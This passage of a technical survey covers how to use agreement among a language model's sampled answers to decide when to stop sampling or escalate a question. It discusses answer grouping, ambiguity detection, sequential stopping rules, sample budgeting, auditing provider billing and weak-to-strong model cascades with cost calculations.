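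The usual remedy, the two-way entailment test, fails on simple paraphrases. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested 1,000 pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." The entailment models gave these pairs an average similarity of only 0.29. General-purpose embeddings had the opposite problem. Pairs in which only the key fact differed had an average similarity of 0.91, so the embeddings would merge Paris with Madrid.

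Hoche and colleagues trained a small model to compare answers instead. It reads each answer together with the question, and it learned from sampled answers that a larger model had marked right or wrong. Training taught it to represent two correct answers to the same question as similar, and a correct and an incorrect one as different. The model improved existing disagreement scores in 120 of 126 test settings, and the best combination reached an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest earlier method. The model needs only one pass per answer.

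A different grouping method can also make results worse. When *Anchor and Check* (2026) replaced exact matching with a small entailment model on two sets of short trivia questions, the AUROC of every agreement-based method fell by 0.011 to 0.026. Short answers leave little room for paraphrase, so the entailment model's mistakes probably outweighed the paraphrases it caught. A developer should check a sample of merged and separated answers by hand before adopting a more elaborate method.

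Database queries are especially prone to false splits because, as Bouchard and colleagues found, judges that read the code often treat equivalent queries as different. Ziletti and D'Ambrosi (2026), in *Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models*, avoid this in a system that queries patient records. They run each query, turn the returned data into a sentence, and compare the sentences. This method correctly matches two queries that join the tables in a different order but return the same count. However, it also matches queries with different logic if they happen to return the same number.

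### Answers that the program cannot read

Some samples contain no usable answer because the model reached its length limit, ignored the requested format or declined to answer. Others contain the right answer, but the program extracts something else. If the program takes the last number in "Henry covers 25 miles of the 60", it records a vote for 60 instead of 25.

The chance of at least one such failure rises quickly with the number of samples. One of Torrielli and colleagues' models gave empty responses 14% of the time. If failures at this rate are random, each counts as a separate answer, and the remaining samples always agree, then at least one of five samples fails on 53% of questions (1 − 0.86⁵), and two or more fail on 15%. A system that escalates when the agreement share is below 0.8 would therefore escalate 15% of questions, even though the model never gave conflicting answers.

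Refusals cause a similar problem because models word them differently each time. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits in which language models grouped short factual answers with about 94% accuracy, and most of the errors came from putting long refusals in separate groups. Five refusals can then look like five conflicting answers. A refusal may still be a good reason to escalate, but the system should count it as a refusal.

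Samples that reach the length limit also need a separate count. A reasoning model probably reaches the limit more often on problems that are difficult for it, so dropping these samples could hide a sign that a question is hard. Drawing them again with a higher limit shows whether the model's answers would have matched.

### Finding the cause of a split

The way votes are split among answers is a poor guide to why the samples disagree. Staliūnaitė and colleagues tried to detect ambiguous AmbigQA questions from the number of answer clusters, their entropy and the margin between the top two. Each measure reached an AUROC of about 0.54, barely better than guessing. Classifiers that used the model's hidden states reached 0.71 to 0.73. A developer without access to hidden states has to look at the answers themselves or sample again under changed conditions, starting with the check that takes the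 least work.

| Cause | Check | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable answers | Count empty, cut-off and malformed samples separately | Fix the extraction or raise the limit, then redraw them |
| Failed grouping | Read one answer from each cluster | Merge equivalent clusters and recount |
| Several valid answers | See whether the answers are compatible | Return any of them, or a short list |
| Ambiguous question | Fix one reading and sample again | Ask the user which reading they mean |
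| Gap in knowledge or reasoning | The vote still splits under a fixed reading | Retrieve facts, escalate or abstain |

In *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) automate checking whether answers are compatible. "Tbilisi" and "Atlanta" cannot both be the capital of the same Georgia, but "Rome", "Italy" and "Europe" are all correct locations for the Colosseum. Their method generates up to ten distinct answers, labels each pair as entailing, neutral or contradictory, and passes the labels to a trained classifier. The pattern of contradictions matters as well as their number. A single invented answer contradicts all the others, which remain compatible with each other, whereas contradictions between answers to an ambiguous question are spread across the whole set.

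On factual questions, the method had an F1 score of 86 for unambiguous questions and 61 for ambiguous ones. F1 combines precision and recall, and 100 is perfect, so a score of 61 implies many missed cases or false alarms. A rule based only on answer frequencies scored zero on the unambiguous questions because it counted paraphrases as separate answers. The classifier was trained on questions from the same collection, so it may do worse on others.

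Contradictions can also mean that the model is guessing, so fixing one reading of the question is a better test. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) requires the rewritten question to have exactly one answer, which must also be a valid answer to the original question. "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" becomes clear if the user specifies the 1967 animated film. "Who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 animated film?" is equally clear, but it fails the second condition because it asks about a different character.

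Ziletti and D'Ambrosi ran this test on ambiguous questions with two or three known readings, drawing three answers per reading from each of five models. Among AmbigQA questions with high overall disagreement, accuracy was 56.6% when the answers mostly agreed within each reading and 21.1% when they did not. A system that escalated based on overall disagreement would have treated both groups alike. The gap ranged from 5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 60 for Kimi K2 Thinking. The test requires up to nine extra answers per question, and a deployed system also has to generate the readings itself.

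Another way to detect ambiguity is to have the model list the possible readings of a question without answering it. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) prompts a model for clarified versions of a question, groups the versions that mean the same, and computes the entropy over the groups. This detected ambiguity slightly better than comparing answers (an average AUROC of 0.633 compared with 0.609) and used 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens. Comparing answers can also miss ambiguity because a model may give the same guess under every reading, a problem this method avoids. But an AUROC of 0.633 is low, so the list of readings is better used to draft a question for the user than to decide whether to ask one.

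### Asking the user

One short clarifying question can get the missing detail, but models rarely ask one unless told to. In *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), 80% to 95% of responses gave an answer with no refusal or question, even though the models often recognized ambiguity when asked to judge it. Claude models asked most often. Developers therefore have to build the step into the system or request it in the prompt.

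The question also has to identify what is missing. *ClarEval* (2026) describes coding agents that most often fail at this by silently assuming a meaning, for example that "clean up" the data means deleting rows with missing values. They may also ask something generic, such as whether the user can give more details, or invent a constraint and carry on. Presenting the competing clusters as options makes the question specific, and the user only has to choose between, say, the country of Georgia and the US state.

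A system can handle some ambiguous questions without asking the user to clarify. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) includes a question in its benchmark only if no reading is the obvious default and the answer changes with the reading. A deployed system could sensibly apply the same conditions before asking for clarification. Most people who ask whose face is on the ten-dollar bill probably mean the US one, as Nahum and colleagues note, so the system can answer and state its assumption. If two readings of a question about the tallest building lead to the same building, the user may not need to choose.

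### Why the split can still be useful

One could object that these splits aren't false alarms, because an ambiguous request needs attention even if a bigger model can't help. Hamidieh and colleagues argue that a model's disagreement with itself reveals ambiguity in the data, while disagreement between models reveals the limits of the models. On this view, the score is working correctly, and the mistake is to respond to every split by spending more. A stronger model's samples may disagree just as much. *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) therefore subtracts the stronger model's disagreement with itself when estimating the gain from calling it.

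The objection is strongest where choosing an interpretation without telling the user would do harm. Ziletti and D'Ambrosi give the example "How many patients over 18 have atopic dermatitis?" The age could be the patient's age now or at diagnosis, and each reading produces a plausible count. A researcher who receives one number can't tell that the system chose between them. If the samples disagree, the system at least has a reason to ask which reading the researcher meant.

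The objection doesn't apply to requests with many acceptable answers, where nothing needs fixing, or to errors in grouping and extraction, which only the developer can fix. Disagreement is also an unreliable sign of ambiguity, because a model's samples often all use the same reading of the question. A system for patient records would need to check for multiple readings even when all five samples return the same count.

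## Drawing more samples while the vote is open

When samples disagree about a clear question with one right answer, the simplest way to escalate is to draw more samples from the same model. A fixed number, such as forty, is too many if the first few all agree and may be too few if two answers are nearly tied. An adaptive system checks the vote as samples arrive and stops once more samples seem unlikely to change the leading answer.

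### A stopping rule for the two leading answers

Many later stopping rules build on Adaptive-Consistency, which Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Let's Sample Step by Step*. After each sample, the system computes the probability that the leading answer really is more likely than the runner-up. It stops sampling when this probability reaches a threshold, normally 0.95, or when it has drawn a maximum number of samples, usually 40.

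Suppose the leader has *v*₁ votes and the runner-up *v*₂. The rule ignores votes for other answers. Let *q* be the chance that a vote for one of these two answers goes to the leader. For a given *q*, the probability of the observed votes is proportional to *q* to the power *v*₁ times (1 − *q*) to the power *v*₂. If every value of *q* was equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule turns this expression into a Beta distribution with parameters *v*₁ + 1 and *v*₂ + 1. The leader is truly ahead if *q* is above one half, so the rule computes

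$$P\left(q>\tfrac{1}{2}\right)=\frac{\int_{1/2}^{1} q^{v_1}(1-q)^{v_2}\,dq}{\int_{0}^{1} q^{v_1}(1-q)^{v_2}\,dq}$$

For a unanimous vote this simplifies to 1 − (1/2)^(*v*₁ + 1). With one vote for the runner-up, it becomes 1 − (*v*₁ + 3)/2^(*v*₁ + 2).

| Leader's votes | Runner-up's votes | Probability that the leader is ahead | With a limit of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.938 | Draw another |
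| 4 | 0 | 0.969 | Stop |
| 4 | 1 | 0.891 | Draw another |
| 5 | 1 | 0.938 | Draw another |
| 6 | 1 | 0.965 | Stop |
| 8 | 2 | 0.967 | Stop |
| 9 | 3 | 0.954 | Stop |

A fixed threshold of 0.6 on the agreement share accepted Henry's 25 miles with four votes out of five. At the same 4 to 1 split, the Beta rule keeps sampling until 25 miles gets two more votes.

Aggarwal and colleagues tested the Beta rule on 17 datasets with three models. On average, it needed 3.3 times fewer samples than a fixed budget, and accuracy fell by less than 0.1%. It used 4.4 times fewer samples with GPT-3.5-turbo but only 1.9 times fewer with Vicuna-13B, a smaller open model. For the same average number of samples, it was also more accurate than stopping when the agreement share or vote entropy reached a set threshold. Agreement share and entropy are the same whether 3 out of 3 votes agree or 30 out of 30, whereas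 the Beta probability rises from 0.938 to almost 1.

The probability is only that the leading answer will stay in the lead. If the first four samples all give the wrong answer 40, that probability is 0.969, so the system stops sampling and returns 40. Aggarwal and colleagues expect their method to fail wherever self-consistency fails.

### What a firmer guarantee costs

Even as a statement about the leader, the 0.95 holds only on average, assuming all values of *q* are equally common, and not for each question. Suppose a model gives two answers with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. The less likely answer wins the first four votes 4.1% of the time and reaches 6 to 1 in another 1.8% of cases. The rule therefore stops within seven samples with the less likely answer ahead 5.9% of the time, and later votes add to this. This happens because checking after every sample gives the less likely answer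 many chances to pull ahead by luck.

Other rules keep the error below a chosen level however often the system checks the votes. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) describes one alongside the Beta rule. This rule divides the likelihood of the votes under an even split by their average likelihood over all values of *q*, and stops when the ratio is small enough. With two possible answers and a 5% error limit, it stops after eight unanimous votes or at eleven votes to one, while the Beta rule stops after four unanimous votes or at six to one.

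Singh and Chowdhury (2026), in *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment*, explain such guarantees as a series of bets. When an answer first appears, an imaginary gambler receives one unit of capital and bets part of it, at even odds, that the next sample will give the same answer. If the answer's true share is one half or less, the gambler cannot expect to gain. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the capital ever reaches *k* times its starting value is then at most 1/*k*, no matter when anyone checks.

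E-RWSC runs one such account for every answer. With its default settings, an agreeing vote multiplies the capital by at most 1.8, and a disagreeing vote can cut it to a fifth. For a 10% error limit, the first answer to appear has to reach 20, because the other answers share half of the allowed error. That takes at least six winning bets, since 1.8⁵ is about 19 and 1.8⁶ is about 34, so the rule needs at least seven samples, including the one that opened the account. A reward model, a separate model that scores answers, helps set the stakes. Inaccurate scores slow the rule down but don't affect the guarantee.

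These rules also differ in what they guarantee. E-RWSC certifies that an answer has more than half of the model's probability, so it is unlikely ever to certify an answer with a 40% share, even if every rival has only 20%. *CITE* (2026) instead tests whether an answer fixed in advance is the single most common one, and an answer that passes either test can still be wrong.

Firm guarantees use up a large share of the samples most systems can draw. *BARS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) replayed the same 16 answers per question through various stopping rules. The answers came from Qwen2.5-7B on 80 GSM8K problems and 80 MATH competition problems.

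| Rule | GSM8K accuracy | Samples | MATH accuracy | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 81.2% | 1 | 48.8% | 1 |
| Stop on a unanimous window of three | 88.8% | 4.3 | 73.8% | 6.0 |
| Adjust the budget to estimated difficulty | 88.8% | 2.8 | 72.5% | 4.0 |
| Stop when later votes are unlikely to overturn the lead | 88.8% | 4.3 | 73.8% | 7.7 |
| Martingale certificate | 88.8% | 15.8 | 73.8% | 15.8 |
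| All 16 samples | 88.8% | 16 | 73.8% | 16 |

The martingale certificate, another rule that stays valid at any stopping time, almost never stopped early here. The heuristic rules matched the full vote, or missed it by one question, with 18% to 48% of the samples. The unanimous window is the simplest of them, and it keeps the user waiting less than a rule that checks after every sample, because a system can draw all the samples in a window in parallel.

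Liu and colleagues' own rule can also abstain. It estimates the gap between the top two answers and stops without choosing one if the remaining budget looks too small to separate them. It answered 81.2% of the GSM8K questions and half of the MATH questions, and 93.8% and 82.5% of those answers were correct. But the full vote was right on about two thirds of the questions where the rule abstained (10 of 15 on GSM8K and 26 of 40 on MATH). Abstention is therefore a better reason to try something else than to discard the answer.

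With larger budgets, the stricter rules gain some accuracy. Singh and Chowdhury tested Qwen2.5-3B on MATH-500 with a cap of 512 samples. ConSol, which applies a classical sequential test to the top two answers, stopped after 12 samples on average and reached 74.8%. The martingale certificate reached 77.4% with 218 samples, and E-RWSC reached 78.0% with 196. E-RWSC also uses the reward model to choose the answer when it hits the cap, so better stopping doesn't account for all of its lead.

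All these guarantees assume independent samples. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) points out that if reasoning is correlated across samples, a certificate that looks valid may certify the wrong claim. For example, if a system saves money by branching several answers from one half-finished chain of thought, the votes may reflect where that chain tends to lead rather than the answer the model would give most often across independent samples.

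### Learning more from each sample

The number of samples needed to settle a vote grows roughly as one over the square of the gap between the top two answers, so a close vote needs many more. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the minimum number of samples needed by any rule that uses only the answers and keeps to a small error limit. With a 5% limit, the minimum is about 12 samples when the top two answers have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.1, but about 420 when they have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3.

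Their method, ASC-D, reduces this number by reading the probabilities of all the options at the end of each chain of thought, whereas a plain vote records only the letter drawn from them. After one Llama model's chain, for instance, options A to D had probabilities of 0.26, 0.43, 0.21 and 0.10. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam, ASC-D needed 46% to 96% fewer samples than answer-only rules, and the reduction was largest when the gap was small.

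The gain disappears if every chain ends with nearly all the probability on one option, because the probabilities then contain no more information than a vote. This happens in at least one common model, Qwen2.5-7B. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) found that even when a sample disagreed with the model's majority answer, the odds of its chosen letter over the next option were typically about 780 million to one. ASC-D would probably save little with that model. It also needs token probabilities and a known list of options.

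*Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives confident samples more weight in the Beta rule. Each sample's weight is at least 1 and grows with the model's confidence in the least certain parts of its reasoning. If two matching samples each have a weight of 2, they count as four unanimous votes, and the system stops after two. With Gemma-3-4B on GSM8K, the ordinary Beta rule cut computation by 62.5% compared with 16 samples per question. The full method, which can also accept a single confident sample, cut it by 71.1%. Accuracy was about 92% in all three cases. The weights save samples without improving the answers, which is compatible with Althoubi's finding that weighted votes do not beat a plain majority.

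Two samples can also be more informative if the model produces them in different ways. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (Saparkhan, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) draws one chain of thought and one program that computes the answer, and stops if the two agree. If they differ, it keeps alternating between the formats until an answer appears in both, while also applying the Beta rule. Across five models and five sets of mostly mathematical problems, 78.6% of questions needed only two samples, and the method used 9.3 times fewer samples than the usual 40.

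Saparkhan and colleagues found that stopping on such an agreement was safe at least 99% of the time for every model. They count a stop as safe if the agreed answer is correct or if the full vote would also have been wrong, so stopping early almost never lost a correct answer that the full vote would have found. The fraction of agreed answers that are correct can be much lower.

### Deciding after one sample

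A system saves the most computation when it can skip the vote entirely. Kim and colleagues accept a single answer if its confidence is above the average for correct answers and above a threshold that met a target accuracy on labelled examples. Without labels, they fit two overlapping bell curves to the confidence scores and treat the one centred on higher scores as the correct answers.

Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Sample*, train a small neural network for this decision. It reads one finished chain of thought sentence by sentence, along with the probability of each answer option after each sentence, the model's uncertainty about its next words, and simple features of the text such as hedging words. It then estimates the probability that the answer is correct. If the estimate is above a threshold, the system returns the answer. Otherwise, it draws more samples and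 takes a vote.

They trained the network on medical exam questions and applied it to three other multiple-choice sets, changing only the threshold. On average across five open models, the system used 71.7% fewer tokens than voting on every question, while accuracy fell by 0.41 points, with an uncertainty of 0.58. It also used 36.6% fewer tokens than a voting method that stops early.

This saving is large partly because Xiong and colleagues chose each threshold to save as many tokens as possible while staying within half a point of the best validation accuracy. On the harder GPQA questions, Thoria and colleagues could skip the vote only 20% to 30% of the time while still catching nearly every error. A developer also needs labelled questions to set the threshold, as well as the model's token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

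### Sharing a budget between questions

A rule that treats each question separately draws the most samples on the closest votes, where another sample often helps least. For example, a model might answer three questions, each with two possible answers, and give the more likely answer with probabilities of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.52. Going from five votes to seven raises the chance that the more likely answer wins by 0.1, 3.7 and 0.6 points respectively. The gain is small on the first question because the more likely answer already wins almost every time, and small on the third because the two answers are almost equally likely.

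The experiment with a cap of 512 samples shows how unevenly samples can be distributed across questions. E-RWSC certified an answer on 326 of the 500 questions, after 27.5 samples on average, and 94.5% of those answers were correct. The other 174 questions ran to the cap. Singh and Chowdhury's averages imply that these questions used about 91% of all samples and only about 47% of their answers were correct. Raising the cap from 24 to 512 increased the average number of samples more than twelvefold, from 15.6 to 196, and raised accuracy by 3.6 points.

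*PETS* (2026) divides a fixed total number of samples among a batch of questions to maximize the chance that each vote returns the answer that infinitely many samples would give. *Route-Verify-Vote* (2026) more simply draws 32 samples at a time and continues only on questions where the vote margin is small. The number of questions still being sampled fell from 1,000 to 387, 226, 152, 50, 19 and finally 1 at selected stages. The method averaged 63.4 samples per question and reached 77.3% accuracy.

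Shared budgets suit work that arrives in batches, such as marking exams or labelling documents. A chatbot cannot delay answering one user until other users' questions arrive, but it can use past questions to set a sensible cap.

### What more votes can change

All these methods try to identify the answer the model would give most often if sampled forever. Finding that answer helps only if it is correct. The table shows how often a majority vote is right when there are two possible answers.

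| Chance that one sample is correct | 1 vote | 5 votes | 15 votes | 25 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60% | 68% | 79% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 32% | 21% | 15% |

*Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) also puts the boundary at 0.5 and finds that voting lowers performance on questions below it. That boundary is exact only if all wrong samples give the same answer. Suppose 40% of samples are correct and the other 60% are spread evenly over three wrong answers. The correct answer is still the most common, so three votes raise the chance of returning it from 40% to 45%, and with enough votes that chance approaches 100%. If the 60% all fall on one wrong answer, adding votes pushes the chance toward zero. In the long run, more votes help only when the correct answer is the model's most likely one.

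A set of questions usually contains both kinds, so average accuracy can rise and then fall as the number of votes increases. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) cites a study by Chen and colleagues that found this pattern. Suppose the model answers half of the questions correctly with probability 0.85 and the other half with probability 0.45, again with two possible answers. Average accuracy is 65% with one vote, 69% with five, and 65% again with 25. After five votes, accuracy on the easier half can barely rise any further, while accuracy on the harder half keeps falling.

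To measure how common such losses are on a hard exam, Bahuguna drew 64 samples for each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond from two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, and compared the accuracy of a 64-sample vote with that of a single sample. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because accuracy rose a lot on a minority of questions. The largest gains were 66 points for Qwen and 70 for Llama, and the largest losses were 47 and 46.

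The two percentages mostly reflect how hard the exam was for these models. A vote that is right on 36.9% of the questions is wrong on about 63%, and almost all of those count as losses, even where only one of 64 samples was right. On an exam where the model's most likely answer is usually correct, the same calculation would show few losses. Llama's single-sample score is barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so Qwen's results are stronger evidence.

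Bahuguna then tested whether agreement could identify the questions worth a full vote. The system drew eight samples, returned the majority answer if at least 75% of them agreed, and otherwise voted over 64 samples. This used an average of 40.4 samples per question for Qwen and 45.6 for Llama. Accuracy was 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, within 0.2 points of always voting over 64. None of the 22 settings did meaningfully better.

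Using the answer key to choose the best number of votes for each question would have raised accuracy to 48.6% for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama. These figures are somewhat inflated because the same samples were used to choose the number of votes and to measure the resulting accuracy. Bahuguna estimates the realistic gain over a single sample at 10 to 12 points for Qwen and 11 to 14 for Llama.

An earlier version of the study attributed the failure of agreement to a general mismatch between confidence and correctness, but the revised version does not explain it. The way the gate works accounts for part of the failure. If six of eight samples agree, the same answer will usually win among 64 samples, so stopping early saves samples but rarely changes the answer. To improve accuracy, the gate would have to detect answers that hold their lead but are wrong, and agreement did not identify them. When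 at least 75% of all samples agreed, Qwen's majority answer was right 52.5% of the time and Llama's only 28.6%.

The result may not carry over to stronger models. Neither of the two models is a reasoning model. Attempts to add three reasoning models failed because one was unavailable and the others needed longer outputs than the budget allowed. A stronger model would probably give the correct answer most often on more of these questions, so voting would hurt fewer of them. But when it gives the same wrong answer in every sample, more votes cannot correct it either.

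### When the provider decides how many samples to draw

Some providers run the vote themselves and charge for every sample, so they earn more from longer votes. One safeguard would be to make the provider commit to a stopping rule and show the user all the answers in order, so that anyone can check whether the vote should have ended earlier. Qiu and colleagues show that a dishonest provider can pass this check and still overcharge.

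Suppose the provider uses the Beta rule with a limit of 0.95, and the first four samples all give 25. An honest provider stops and charges for four samples, but a dishonest one draws a fifth. If it gives 40, the provider places it before the last answer and reports 25, 25, 25, 40, 25. The vote is now 4 to 1, so under the rule sampling cannot stop before the seventh sample. The model produced every answer on the bill, and in the reported order the rule is never met before the last one. If the fifth sample gives 25 instead, the trick fails, and the provider discards it and reports the original four.

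The trick works best on contested questions, because the next sample is more likely to differ from the last. With Llama-3.2-3B on AIME problems, it added a median of 5 samples but an average of 101, since a few questions received hundreds or thousands. On the easier GSM8K problems, the median was zero. Qiu and colleagues simulated these votes by redrawing from stored answers, with a limit of 5,000 extra samples per question. Their simulation shows that the fraud is feasible, but it is not evidence that any provider commits it.

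They also consider an auditor who compares how likely the reported sequence is under honest and dishonest sampling. This is the most powerful kind of test for a single question, but the provider can run it too and stop adding samples just before it would raise an alarm. With false accusations limited to 10%, the provider could still overcharge substantially, and changing the limit made little difference.

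Qiu and colleagues suggest combining evidence from many questions, since frequent cheating is harder to hide. An auditor could also test across many reports whether the order of answers looks random, because the trick moves dissenting answers forward. For open models, secure hardware or cryptographic proofs could confirm that the provider ran the computation as agreed, but this is difficult when the model's weights are secret. Developers avoid this problem if they request samples one at a time and apply the stopping rule themselves.

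## Sending contested questions to a stronger model

A stronger model may correct mistakes that more votes cannot, but calling it for every question is expensive. A cascade calls it only when the weak model's votes are split:

1. Draw *K* samples from the weak model and extract the final answer from each.
2. Group matching answers and compute the agreement share.
3. If the share reaches the escalation threshold, return the majority answer.
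4. Otherwise, send the question to the strong model and return its answer.

The strong model normally receives only the question, and the system discards the weak model's answers.

### When a cascade saves money

Let *w* be the cost of one weak sample, *s* the cost of one strong answer, and *f* the fraction of questions that escalate. Every question needs *K* weak samples, and only the escalated ones need a strong answer, so the average cost per question is

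$$C = Kw + fs$$

Calling the strong model every time costs *s*. The cascade is cheaper if *Kw* + *fs* < *s*, which means

$$f < 1 - \frac{Kw}{s}$$

Suppose the system draws five weak samples. If a strong answer costs 30 times as much as a weak sample, the limit is 1 − 5/30, so the cascade saves money if it escalates fewer than 83% of questions. If a strong answer costs only three times as much, the limit is 1 − 5/3, which is negative because five weak samples cost more than one strong answer. The cascade then loses money even if it escalates no questions. The table gives the limit for other cases.

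| Cost of a strong answer, in weak samples | 3 samples | 5 samples | 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Never saves | Never saves | Never saves |
| 4 | 25% | Never saves | Never saves |
| 8 | 63% | 38% | Never saves |
| 10 | 70% | 50% | Never saves |
| 30 | 90% | 83% | 67% |

Many current pairs of models fall in the middle rows. According to *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), a million output tokens cost $12 from Gemini 3.1 Pro in September 2026, $3 from Gemini 3 Flash and $1.50 from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. If all three write answers of the same length, five votes from Flash cost more than one answer from Pro. With five votes from Flash-Lite, about 38% of questions can be escalated to Pro before the total cost exceeds that of sending every question directly to Pro.

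However, models often write answers of different lengths, so the price per token can be misleading. On *Razavi-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about analog circuits, Gemini 4 Carbon wrote about 3.5 times as many tokens per answer as Gemini 4 Argon, at the same price per token. *Switchcraft* (2026) reports that the cheap GPT-5-nano used hidden reasoning tokens on 86% of queries, compared with 12% for GPT-5.3-chat, so GPT-5-nano was much more expensive than its token price suggests. If a weak model is eight times cheaper per token but writes twice as many tokens, it is only four times cheaper per answer, and five votes from it cost more than one answer from the strong model. Developers should therefore work out *w* and *s* from their own bills.

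Whether the cascade saves money also depends on what it is compared with. *Conformal Cascade* (Dou, Lian and Li, 2026) derives the same break-even condition and gives an example in which the strong model costs 2.7 times as much as the weak one. If the weak model's answer is accepted for 80% of questions, the cascade saves 43%. But the system draws 16 samples from each model it uses, so the saving is relative to drawing 16 strong answers per question. Sixteen weak samples cost about as much as six strong answers at that ratio, so a developer who would otherwise call the strong model once would lose money.

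### The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 cascade

Yue and colleagues tested this design in 2023, when the price gap between weaker and stronger models was unusually wide. They drew 20 samples per question from GPT-3.5-turbo and, for escalated questions, took a majority vote over three samples from GPT-4. On six datasets of mathematical, symbolic and causal reasoning, their best cascades averaged about 92.9% accuracy, compared with 93.1% for using GPT-4 on every question, at roughly 40% of the cost.

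That baseline also used three GPT-4 samples per question. A single greedy GPT-4 answer scored 92.6% and cost 74% as much as three samples, because most of the cost came from a long prompt with eight worked examples. With a threshold of 0.6, a cascade scored 92.7% at 39% of the three-sample cost. It saved about 48% compared with the single GPT-4 call, rather than the 61% it saved compared with three samples.

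Yue and colleagues compared two rules for deciding when to escalate. The vote rule pools all the samples and compares the agreement share with a threshold, as in the steps above. The verify rule finds the majority answer under each of two different prompts and accepts the answer only if the two match. It needs no threshold and tolerates a few stray samples, but a developer cannot adjust it to fit a budget. When one prompt asked for written reasoning and the other for a short program, the rules did about equally well, with the vote rule reaching 92.7% accuracy at 39% of the cost and the verify rule 92.5% at 40%.

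Mixing the two formats mattered more than the choice of rule. With written reasoning alone, the vote rule reached only 90.4% at the same cost. Yue and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo often repeated a mistake when given a second set of worked examples, but often avoided it when writing a program. In one problem, two brothers spend $3 on lemons and $2 on sugar for each gallon of lemonade, which they sell for $10. The question is how much they spent on lemons if they made a profit of $25. Under both sets of examples, the written reasoning divided the profit by the $10 price to get the number of gallons, and gave $7.50. The program subtracted the costs from the price first, which gave five gallons and the correct answer, $15.

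The program can be useful even when its answer is wrong. In another problem, the correct answer was 80 yards. Both written solutions left out part of a runner's distance and gave 280, while the program used a wrong length and gave 6,520. Because the answers differed, the question went to GPT-4. When the program did not repeat the mistake in the written solutions, it was correct 43% of the time and made a different mistake the other 57%.

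The difference was largest on Navigate, a task about following directions. Even when the cascade accepted only unanimous votes, written reasoning alone gave 90.1% accuracy, well below GPT-4's 97.5%. Many wrong answers must therefore have been unanimous, so no threshold could have caught them. Mixing the formats raised accuracy to 96.4% with a threshold of just 0.55, but the cost rose from 24% to 37% of the baseline because the cascade sent more questions to the stronger model.

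Drawing 40 samples from the weak model instead of 20 raised the cost without identifying hard questions any better. Replacing GPT-3.5-turbo with the weaker Llama 2 13B removed most of the savings on two of three datasets. On GSM8K, only 16% of Llama's votes had an agreement share above 0.6, compared with 77% for GPT-3.5-turbo, so nearly every question went to GPT-4. Agreement still indicated a correct answer, since Llama was right 92% of the time when its samples did agree.

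Yue and colleagues also tried giving GPT-4 the weaker model's two conflicting answers as hints. This raised its accuracy on escalated questions about dates from 89.2% to 91.0%, but lowered it from 89.1% to 86.7% on GSM8K and from 77.4% to 72.7% on causal reasoning. GPT-4 tended to follow the hints even when both were wrong, which is a good reason to discard the weaker model's answers.

### Switching to a comparable model

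A second model that is no stronger than the first can still help if it makes different mistakes. *Do We Truly Need So Many Samples?* (Chen, Xun and colleagues, 2026) introduces ModelSwitch, which divides a fixed number of samples equally among several models. With two models and 16 samples, the first model answers eight times. If all eight answers match, the system returns that answer. Otherwise, the second model also answers eight times, and the system takes a weighted vote over all 16. A model's answers get more weight if they agree with each other and if the model has been more accurate in the past.

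With an unweighted vote, stopping after a unanimous first round cannot change the result if ties go to the first model. The leading answer already has eight votes, and the eight skipped samples from the second model could at most produce a tie.

Chen and colleagues tested ModelSwitch on six datasets with GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. On average, it used 34% fewer samples than the full 16 per question. It used 9.2 per question on GSM8K, so the first model's answers disagreed on about 15% of questions. On MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice exam, it used 13.4, which implies disagreement on about 68%.

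Accuracy also improved. On the mathematics benchmark MathBench, ModelSwitch reached 79.7% with a budget of 16 samples, while voting over 16 samples from a single model reached 75.3% with Gemini 1.5 Flash and 72.7% with GPT-4o mini. With three models and a budget of 15 samples, ModelSwitch scored 63.2% on MMLU-Pro, 10.2 points above the best single model. That comparison is less fair because the single model answered only once.

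The 34% saving is in samples, not money. Chen and colleagues recommend putting the strongest model first because it is most likely to settle the question alone. If that model is also the most expensive, the skipped samples are the cheaper ones. For example, suppose each model gives 8 samples, at 4 units each from the first model and 1 unit each from the second. Skipping the second model halves the number of samples but saves only 8 of 40 units, or 20%.

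ModelSwitch also accepts any answer that the first model repeats in every sample, even if it is wrong. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) avoids this by always asking two different models once each. If they agree, the system returns their answer, and if not, it uses a panel of four. This was about as accurate as always using the full panel, and more accurate than voting among samples from one model with the same average number of calls. The system can still return a wrong answer when both models make the same mistake, but it doesn't depend on disagreement between one model's samples to detect errors.

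### Cheaper signals than a vote

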